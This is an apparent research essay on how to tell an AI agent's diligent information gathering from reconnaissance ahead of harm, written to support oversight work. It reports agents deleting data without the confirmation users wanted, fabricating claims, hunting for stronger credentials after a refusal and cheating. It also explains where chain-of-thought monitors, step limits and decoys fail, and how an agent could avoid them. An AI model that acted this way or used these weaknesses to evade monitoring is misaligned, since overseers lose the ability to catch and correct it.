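The last two cases, from Shapira and colleagues and Jha and colleagues, are the best evidence of too little checking, because one more look would have exposed the mistake. The other two are less clear. Zenity Labs, which mentions both deletions, says it cannot be sure what caused them without the full transcripts, but it suspects that agents do whatever completes the task. The mailbox agent also failed to ask for the confirmation its user wanted, which no amount of reading files would have replaced.

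Measurements are scarce, but the results for missing web pages allow a rough comparison. Each agent system ran GPT-5 120 times with this fault. These are the medium- and high-severity labels:

| Agent system | Web reconnaissance | False or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| HAL | 83 | 2 |
| Magentic-One | 49 | 1 |
| Codex | 18 | 80 |
| Claw Code | 0 | 2 |

Codex did much less reconnaissance than HAL and Magentic-One but made far more unsupported claims, as one would expect if an agent that can't find a page either keeps searching or makes something up. But Claw Code did very little of either, so an agent doesn't have to trade one fault for the other. The systems also differ in many other ways, the counts leave out ordinary searching, and an agent can make a false claim about something it did check. The comparison is therefore only a reason to measure both faults together.

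The model of permission checks from decision theory shows how a penalty on gathering information could backfire. In its database example, the agent is 95% sure that it has permission. Success is worth 10, and a failure halfway through is worth −100. Checking first, with no penalty, raises the expected value from 4.5 to 9.5. If training or a monitor subtracts 6 for every check, checking first is worth only 3.5, which is less than the 4.5 from going ahead unchecked. The agent then stops running the suspicious-looking command, but there is a 5% chance that it damages the database.

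Gathering more information can also make an agent less safe. Everything an agent reads takes up space in its context, and Anthropic warns that as the context fills, Claude may start to forget earlier instructions and make more mistakes. If those instructions include limits on the task, an agent that explores widely with no bad purpose could forget the limits and overstep them.

It therefore makes more sense to discourage particular kinds of information gathering than to discourage all of it. Claude Code's "auto mode" is closer to this approach. A separate model reviews commands before they run and blocks those that expand the task's scope or touch unknown infrastructure, while routine work goes ahead. But that model still has to judge what falls within the task's scope, which again raises the problem of deciding what the task needs.

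### Written reasoning as evidence of purpose

An agent's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, can help distinguish diligence from a precursor when its commands don't. Before opening the credentials file, the agent in the upload run might write that the `deploy` key could be out of date, while the agent in the blocked run might write that the machine could hold a stronger key. A monitor that read the blocked agent's reasoning could step in before the agent had found anything. METR relied on this kind of evidence when it concluded that an OpenAI agent's seemingly idle tests of Artifactory were already part of an attempt to cheat.

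In 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explained why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). On sufficiently hard tasks, models had to write down intermediate steps because the text served as their working memory.

That explanation covers long chains of reasoning, but deciding to open a file takes very little thought. An agent can run `cat` without writing any reason for it, so a single file read is one of the worst cases for this type of monitor.

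An agent's reasoning can also describe what it did without explaining why. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes "influence" (why a model behaved as it did) from "process" (the steps it took or the topics it thought about). Telling diligence from a precursor requires knowing about influence. The sentence "I will check the credentials file" accurately records process, but it fits all three runs.

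The evidence from models' reasoning is also getting weaker. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are declining. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are declining faster than the institute expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their steps, and they are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), points out that the institute tested this second ability only under explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

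OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text, and models with certain architectural changes, reason better without writing anything down. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

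This is less reassuring than OpenAI's finding in March 2026 that leading models struggled to control their written reasoning and that further training after the initial stage reduced their control. Both results could be right, since different kinds of training can have different effects, but the March result may not hold for the models of December. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's own documentation as saying that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehavior than that of earlier models.

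Developers can also weaken this evidence by accident. Known risks include training against a monitor and letting the reasoning leak into what training grades, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards to the list. If training penalizes an agent for writing that it is looking for a stronger key, the agent may learn to keep looking without writing it down.

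Some evidence suggests that training can reverse the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The stage uses no monitor, so the model cannot learn to fool one. It improved monitorability in all three models they tried it on, whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons. In models with undamaged reasoning, it also made unsafe responses easier to predict. It is still unclear whether the training would make an agent give its real reason for opening a file.

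Measuring a model's internal activations is not yet a good substitute. Zenity Labs stopped a model partway through a piece of harmful advice and used its activations to predict whether it would continue or correct itself. Always guessing "correct itself" was right about 76% of the time, and the best classifier improved on that by only about five percentage points. When trained on one subject, such as medicine, it failed to transfer to another in five of six pairings. Giving advice differs from accessing files, but a detector for credential searches would also have to work on tasks it wasn't trained on.

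For now, an agent's written reasoning is better evidence of bad intent than of innocence. If an agent writes that it wants a key to get around a refusal, a reviewer should believe it. An innocent reason, or no stated reason, used to be fairly reassuring but is becoming less so.

### Does a habit count as instrumental?

It isn't obvious whether the word "instrumental" covers an agent that opens credentials files because doing so often preceded success in training.

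On a strict reading, gathering information out of habit is not instrumental behavior, because the agent doesn't select the action for its expected contribution to the goal. A good deal of evidence points to habit. Anthropic reports that an instruction as mild as "If in doubt, use [tool]" now makes some models use tools too much, which looks more like an easily triggered tendency than a calculation of what each result is worth. Zenity Labs thinks that training ingrains the drive to complete tasks, and that a coding agent that looks for keys after hitting an access problem is expressing that drive.

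Under a looser definition, the habit is instrumental because training reinforced it for its usefulness. But that definition would also cover nearly everything a trained agent does, including its choice of file names, so the word would no longer distinguish worrying behavior from the rest.

A third option is to define "instrumental" by behavior. Shapira and colleagues define mental terms this way. When they write that an agent "believed" something, they refer only to its observable behavior and its own reports. On a behavioral definition, looking is instrumental to the extent that it depends on how useful the information is. Researchers could repeat the blocked run with a `deploy` key that works. If the agent still opens the credentials file, the refusal was not its reason. They could also keep the refusal and tell the agent that the file contains only the `deploy` key. An agent looking for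 a stronger key should then look elsewhere or give up, though it might open the file once to make sure.

This behavioral version seems the most useful of the three because people can test it without settling what goes on inside the model. It also allows for degrees. A trained habit can be quite sensitive to circumstances, for example by appearing only after an access error, and would then be hard to tell from reasoning.

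The immediate danger is the same whether the search was diligence or a precursor, because the agent can use the `admin` key either way. A habit of looking for keys and a habit of using whatever works could together produce the whole blocked run without any calculation.

Whether a search is habitual or serves a specific goal matters for predicting and preventing what comes next. A habitual search will appear in many harmless runs, so it is a poor warning, but it will also tend to happen where a monitor can see it. An agent searching in pursuit of a specific goal may avoid a file that would set off an alarm and find another route. Softer prompts or different training might remove a habit, but blocking one route to a goal does much less if the agent can work out a new one.

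The distinction also matters for assigning responsibility, because judgments of guilt usually depend on purpose as well as damage. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) describe the summer of 2026 as the one in which AI "turned guilty", and argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. In the blocked run, the company can cancel the `admin` key without knowing why the agent looked for it, but it would need to know why before deciding whether to change the prompt, retrain the model or stop using it.

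## How well reconnaissance works as a warning signal

A company that runs thousands of agents a day can't find out why each one opened each file. It needs a signal to pick out the few runs worth examining. The signal has to be much more common in harmful runs than in harmless ones and appear early enough for someone to prevent the harm. Someone also has to act on it. OpenAI's June 27 alert was wasted because staff let the run continue.

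### Why common behavior makes a weak warning

A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of harmful runs that show it divided by the share of harmless runs that show it. Bayes' theorem connects this ratio to the chance of harm:

odds of harm after the signal = odds of harm before the signal × likelihood ratio

The odds before the signal come from the base rate, the share of all runs that are harmful. This example assumes that one run in 1,000 is harmful, so the odds start at 1 to 999. The percentages in the second and third columns below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

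| Signal | Harmful runs that show it | Harmless runs that show it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flagged run is harmful | Flagged runs per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General exploration | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.11% | 90,005 |
| Reading outside the task | 95% | 5% | 19 | 1.9% | 5,090 |
| Probing of oversight | 40% | 0.1% | 400 | 29% | 140 |

The chance of harm is 0.10% across all runs and 0.11% in runs where the agent explores, so exploration is not a useful warning sign. Reading outside the task is 19 times as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones, but 98% of the runs it flags are harmless. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per run, checking all the flagged runs takes about 850 hours.

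More than a quarter of the runs that probed oversight are harmful, and checking all of them takes only 23 hours. But this signal misses 60 of the 100 harmful runs. Its absence is only mildly reassuring, because the chance that a run is harmful falls only from 0.10% to 0.06%.

The likelihood ratio can't be higher than 1 divided by the share of harmless runs that show the signal. If 90% of harmless agents explore, the ratio is at most 1.11, even if every harmful agent explores too. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, the ratio must be at least 999 for a flagged run to be as likely harmful as not, so at most about one harmless run in 1,000 can show the signal. The more convergent a behavior is, the more harmless agents engage in it, which lowers the maximum ratio.

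Even a weak signal can justify a minor intervention, such as briefly pausing an agent. Suppose a harmful run is 500 times as bad as a pause, and a pause always prevents the harm. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 0.2%. Reading outside the task easily meets that threshold, but general exploration does not.

The base rate also varies with the situation. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, about 4% of agents that needed outside help and had no way to ask for it made an unsafe request. At that rate, an agent that reads outside its task would have a 44% chance of causing harm, if the other percentages stayed the same. But harmless agents also search more widely when something blocks them, so those percentages would probably change. If 25% of harmless agents read outside the task instead of 5%, the chance of harm would be about 14%. A company therefore has to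 measure its signals separately for blocked and unblocked runs.

### Rare intrusions and false alarms

Computer security experts have long treated reconnaissance as an early stage of an attack. In 2011, researchers at the defense company Lockheed Martin described the intrusion "kill chain", a sequence of seven stages that starts with reconnaissance. A defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of the stages.

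MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, separates reconnaissance, which mostly happens before a break-in, from discovery, which is looking around afterward. Discovery includes listing a system's accounts, permissions and running programs, so an attacker's `sudo -l` or `ps aux` would belong there. The catalog describes what attackers do but doesn't measure how often everyone else does the same things, which the likelihood ratio also depends on.

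In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a site with a few dozen users whose computers produce a million log records a day. In his example, two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so one record in 50,000 comes from an intrusion.

Suppose a detector catches every one of those intrusive records and wrongly flags only one innocent record in 100,000. About 66% of its alarms are then true. If it catches only 70% of the intrusive records, that share falls to 58%. But if it catches them all and wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are true. When intrusions are rare, the false alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate.

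Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. He relied instead on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most operators would no longer trust an alarm that is false half the time. He also repeated old advice that an intruder should try to get past burglar alarms during normal operations, when staff are used to false alarms.

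The difference between records and runs matters for agents too. If a monitor checks every command and wrongly flags one harmless command in 1,000, with independent errors, it will flag 9.5% of harmless runs that are 100 commands long. To flag only 0.1% of those runs, as in the last row of the table, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless command in 100,000. A developer who reports a false alarm rate per command may make a monitor sound much more usable than it is.

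### An agent is a stranger with a job to do

Looking around a company's servers is a weaker warning sign in an AI agent than in an outside intruder. An intruder has no legitimate reason to look, so almost any looking is suspicious, but an agent has usually been given access and work that requires looking. A study of human impostors shows why the comparison with computer security fails here.

Ben Salem and Stolfo (2011), in *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection*, tried to detect people using someone else's account. They reasoned that people know their own files and search them narrowly, while an impostor has to search widely. They recorded how 18 computer science students used their own computers for about four days each. Other students then had 15 minutes at a computer that supposedly belonged to a coworker who had gone to lunch.

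One group of these volunteers was told to find information they could use for financial gain. Another group was there innocently because their own hard drive had failed and they had an urgent project to finish. The first group opened far more files on average and spent more of their time browsing folders. Both groups used the same files, so this is good evidence that a person's purpose can affect how much they search.

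The detector counted searches, opened files and folder browsing in two-minute windows. It flagged every window of malicious activity and only 1.1% of the windows from the computers' real owners. An earlier type of detector, based on which applications were running, wrongly flagged 42.1%.

These results are weaker than they look. The owners and the impostors used different machines, which could explain some of the difference. A false alarm rate of 1.1% means between two and three false alarms for every eight hours of activity. The malicious group knew that someone was monitoring them. They used search tools no more than the other groups did, probably to avoid detection, so that measure alone would not have identified them.

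The method also depends on the real user already knowing the files, which an agent usually doesn't. On the first day of the timeout job, an honest agent lists directories and opens unfamiliar files much as an impostor would. *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research* (Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo) distinguishes masqueraders, who take over another person's identity, from traitors, who abuse their own access. An agent has legitimate access, like a potential traitor, but is as unfamiliar with the system as a masquerader, so neither model of normal behavior fits it well.

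A company could instead compare each agent with other agents on the same job. If 1,000 agents have each changed a timeout and three of them also opened a credentials file, those three stand out even though none of the 1,000 had worked on the system before. The comparison works best for repetitive work, and the company has to redo it whenever a new model explores more than the last one.

### Stopping runs that go on too long

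The length of a run is a simple warning sign. Jha and colleagues tested it by calculating what would have happened if they had stopped every agent after a fixed number of steps. This table shows the share of successful, error-free runs that the limit would have cut short.

| Step limit | Runs with unsafe behavior prevented | Successful error-free runs cut short |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.8% (868 of 1,244) | 49.8% (202 of 406) |
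| 5 | 50.1% (623 of 1,244) | 35.5% (144 of 406) |
| 10 | 20.0% (249 of 1,244) | 10.6% (43 of 406) |
| 20 | 5.3% (66 of 1,244) | 4.4% (18 of 406) |

No limit gives a good balance between detections and false alarms. Dividing the second column by the third gives roughly a likelihood ratio, which is never higher than 1.9. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a ratio of 1.9 would raise the chance of harm from 0.10% to 0.19%.

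A limit would probably stop more safe agents than the table shows, because the table leaves out agents that met an error and handled it safely. Errors make runs longer, so a limit would stop many of these agents too.

The table also suggests that there is little time to act, because the affected agents usually misbehaved before their runs were noticeably long. Assuming a limit prevents only unsafe behavior that would have come after it, about half of these agents had misbehaved by step five and 80% by step ten. Setting a different limit for each task might work better, but someone would have to know in advance how long each task should take.

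### Predicting harm from the first steps

Several studies from 2026 test whether a monitor can predict harm from an agent's actions so far. Of these, *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) comes closest to testing information gathering. It concerns sequences such as reading a confidential file, summarizing it, and emailing the summary to an outsider, where each step may look acceptable but the steps together leak data.

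One monitor tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether the agent's actions can be undone. It combines these into a risk level, then uses earlier runs of the same type of task to estimate how likely an agent at that level is to commit a violation within the next few steps.

On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, with an average warning of 3.7 steps, and flagged 11.8% of harmless runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of harmless runs. Showing that model the three most recent actions raised its detection rate only to 57.9% and its false alarm rate to 47.1%.

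The type of task could explain nearly all of this success. Across all 357 runs, agents committed violations in every communication task and in 80% of data-handling tasks, but in 3% to 4% of system administration and debugging tasks. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling run, regardless of what the agent did, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 harmless runs (11.7%). It would do about as well as the real monitor, and its warning would come before the agent's first step.

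Combining different types of task can make the risk levels misleading. Across all tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% for an agent at the highest level short of a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that the second-lowest level occurred disproportionately in communication tasks. Within each type of task, higher levels carried more risk.

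Another problem is that the warning and the violation both included reading sensitive data. A run counted as a violation if the agent had read sensitive data and then used the network in a way it could not undo. The classifier didn't check what the agent had sent, so a run could still count even if the agent had removed every private detail from its email.

Violations were also common, with 38 in the 72 test runs. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, only 0.8% of flagged runs would be harmful at the same detection and false alarm rates.

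#### Preparation that looks innocent

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) avoids some of these problems by pairing harmful and harmless runs of the same task. Its 1,000 short runs come from five areas, including academia and cybersecurity. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes criteria, changes their weights, and discusses which applicants would suit which professors. Each step is defensible, but the hidden aim is to select candidates with ties to particular faculty members. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one.

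The researchers scored monitors with F1, which combines the share of harmful runs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and flagging every run would score 0.667 because half the runs are harmful. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.815. Three models built to filter unsafe content scored between 0.175 and 0.261, so training on openly harmful text did not prepare them for this task.

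Human readers averaged 0.907 after the researchers excluded people who scored below 0.3, so this result shows that careful readers can do the task but doesn't show that an average reviewer would.

Monitors generally scored lower when they saw less of the preparation, so earlier warnings tend to be less accurate. The Qwen3 models also scored lower when they were allowed to reason before answering, by 0.208 for the largest. They often judged each step separately or trusted a plan because it followed formal procedures. A reviewer makes a similar mistake by approving every file read in a transcript because each could have an innocent explanation.

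The researchers then recalculated the results assuming that 8% of runs were harmful, a rate they took from the share of malicious requests that users send to chatbots. Their target was a monitor that missed at most 25% of harmful runs and whose alarms were correct at least 70% of the time. None of the seven models they reported on met both criteria. Google's Gemma3-27B missed only 13.9% of harmful runs, but just 34.9% of its alarms were correct. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, about 0.6% of its alarms would be correct.

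GPT-5.4 missed 30.8% of harmful runs but raised no false alarms in this test. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but a small sample can't show that the true rate is very low. A monitor with no false alarms in 500 harmless runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of 0.6%. At that rate, if it caught the same share of harmful runs as GPT-5.4 and one run in 1,000 were harmful, about 90% of its alarms would be false.

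A language model wrote all of these runs, and each has only five to ten steps. Much of the preparation involves changing rules or persuading people rather than gathering information. The results are therefore better evidence about prediction in general than about reconnaissance.

#### Stopping too soon

A monitor can also identify a danger correctly but step in at the wrong time. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) marks two moments in each of 1,139 simulated runs: the first visible sign of risk, and the step after which the harm would be irreversible. In one run, the first is a notice that some files are tagged as critical assets, and the second is the agent's command to skip the confirmation and delete them all.

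The best of 16 models stopped the agent between those moments and correctly identified the type of risk in 40.7% of runs. On average, the models interrupted before the first sign of risk in 46.6% of runs and too late in 0.4%.

Every run in this benchmark leads toward harm, so Sun and colleagues could not directly measure false alarms on harmless runs. But a monitor that steps in before any sign of risk is reacting to ordinary behavior, and it would presumably interrupt many harmless runs too, since they begin the same way.

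Vocabulary caused some of the premature interruptions. Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones and left the events unchanged. After the change, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's premature interruptions fell in the right window, compared with only 27 of QwQ-32B's, although QwQ-32B had been premature almost as often. A monitor for coding agents could similarly react to the word "credentials" and stop an agent that is only fixing an expired key.

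The best models of December 2026 are well ahead of the ones in these studies and may time their interventions better, but a better model would not remove the need to look at whole runs. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) covers monitors that try to predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. It reports that violations still followed later in the run even when the predictions about single actions were verified.

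*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) proposes tracking an agent's internal state throughout a run. The method measures how that state shifts each time new text enters the context, and accumulates evidence over steps that are each permissible. This could reveal a change of plan that the agent's commands don't show. But an honest agent also changes its plan when it reads an error message, so the method needs testing on harmless runs in which the agent meets obstacles.

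### Adding up weak signals

Hugging Face's detection of the July intrusion is the best real example of combining weak signals. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem on the breach, reports in an article for SANS, a security training organization, that the reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes, each too minor to trigger an escalation.

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real signals from routine noise in its security data. The company says that correlating several signals revealed the compromise. It doesn't say how many signals it correlated or how often the system had raised false alarms before.

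Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. If each of five signals is three times as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones, any one of them raises a 0.1% chance of harm to 0.3%. If the signals are also independent, seeing all five multiplies the odds of harm by 3⁵, or 243, which raises the chance to about 20%.

Signals from one agent are often not independent. A single missing file may lead an honest agent to list directories, check its permissions, read a log and look for a backup. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of those four signals would greatly exaggerate the danger, because they all have the same innocent cause. A monitor has to estimate how often the signals occur together in harmless runs, which is harder than counting each one separately.

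Hugging Face could also interpret probes more easily than an agent's own developer could, because the intruding agents had no assigned work on its internal servers. It could apply the ordinary security assumption that unexplained probing is suspicious. At OpenAI, the agents' assigned work was hacking, so similar probes would have been much weaker evidence.

The detection limited the damage but didn't prevent it. Agents first extracted secrets on Saturday, July 11, and the detection came the following week, according to Hugging Face's disclosure. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that part of the delay was in getting the signal to a person.

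Its responders then tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A company that plans to rely on AI to investigate its warnings should check beforehand that the model will analyze real attack commands.

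Waiting for several signals also takes time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies for how long to wait before responding, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes a detector useless. Waiting some hours may be reasonable with a human intruder, but an agent can take several steps in a minute, so a warning of 3.7 steps may run out before a person has opened the alert. A program would have to pause the agent first and let a person decide afterward.

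### Decoys

A decoy is a file, account or access key that looks valuable but has no legitimate use. Contact with one should therefore be rare in harmless runs, as a high likelihood ratio requires. Ben Salem and Stolfo suggested combining decoy files with their search detector, so that a wide search followed by an opened decoy would count as stronger evidence than either alone. Their group reported that decoys exposed all of its masqueraders within ten minutes. *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011) looks at the trade-offs between the properties that make a decoy effective.

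It matters whether a decoy's alarm goes off when an agent reads the decoy or only when the agent uses it. Suppose a company adds a fake `admin` key to its credentials file. An agent that prints the whole file to find an expired `deploy` key will read the fake one too, so an alarm on reading would flag honest work. An agent that tries to deploy with the fake key has gone well beyond finding the expired one.

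With a real key, the company would get that evidence only as the harm occurred. A fake key opens nothing, so the company learns how the agent responds to a tempting key before the agent can do damage with one. If 30% of harmful agents tried the key and only one harmless agent in 10,000 did, an agent that tried it would have about a 75% chance of being harmful, again assuming that one agent in 1,000 is harmful. These percentages are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

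Lee recommends using decoys widely because agents can't easily tell real credentials and systems from fake ones. He gives no figures for how many agents use the decoys. Honest agents can't easily tell the difference either, so they may also trigger the alarm. If a user tells an agent to get a deployment working with whatever keys are on the machine, trying a decoy key is a reasonable way to follow the instruction. An alarm is much stronger evidence of misconduct if the company has already told its agents which keys they may use.

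Many harmful runs would never touch a decoy. Agents may leave a tempting key unused, as they often did with the solutions that Engländer and colleagues planted. An agent that suspects a test may avoid the decoy. In a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face, one agent could try the key, find that it doesn't work, and warn the others.
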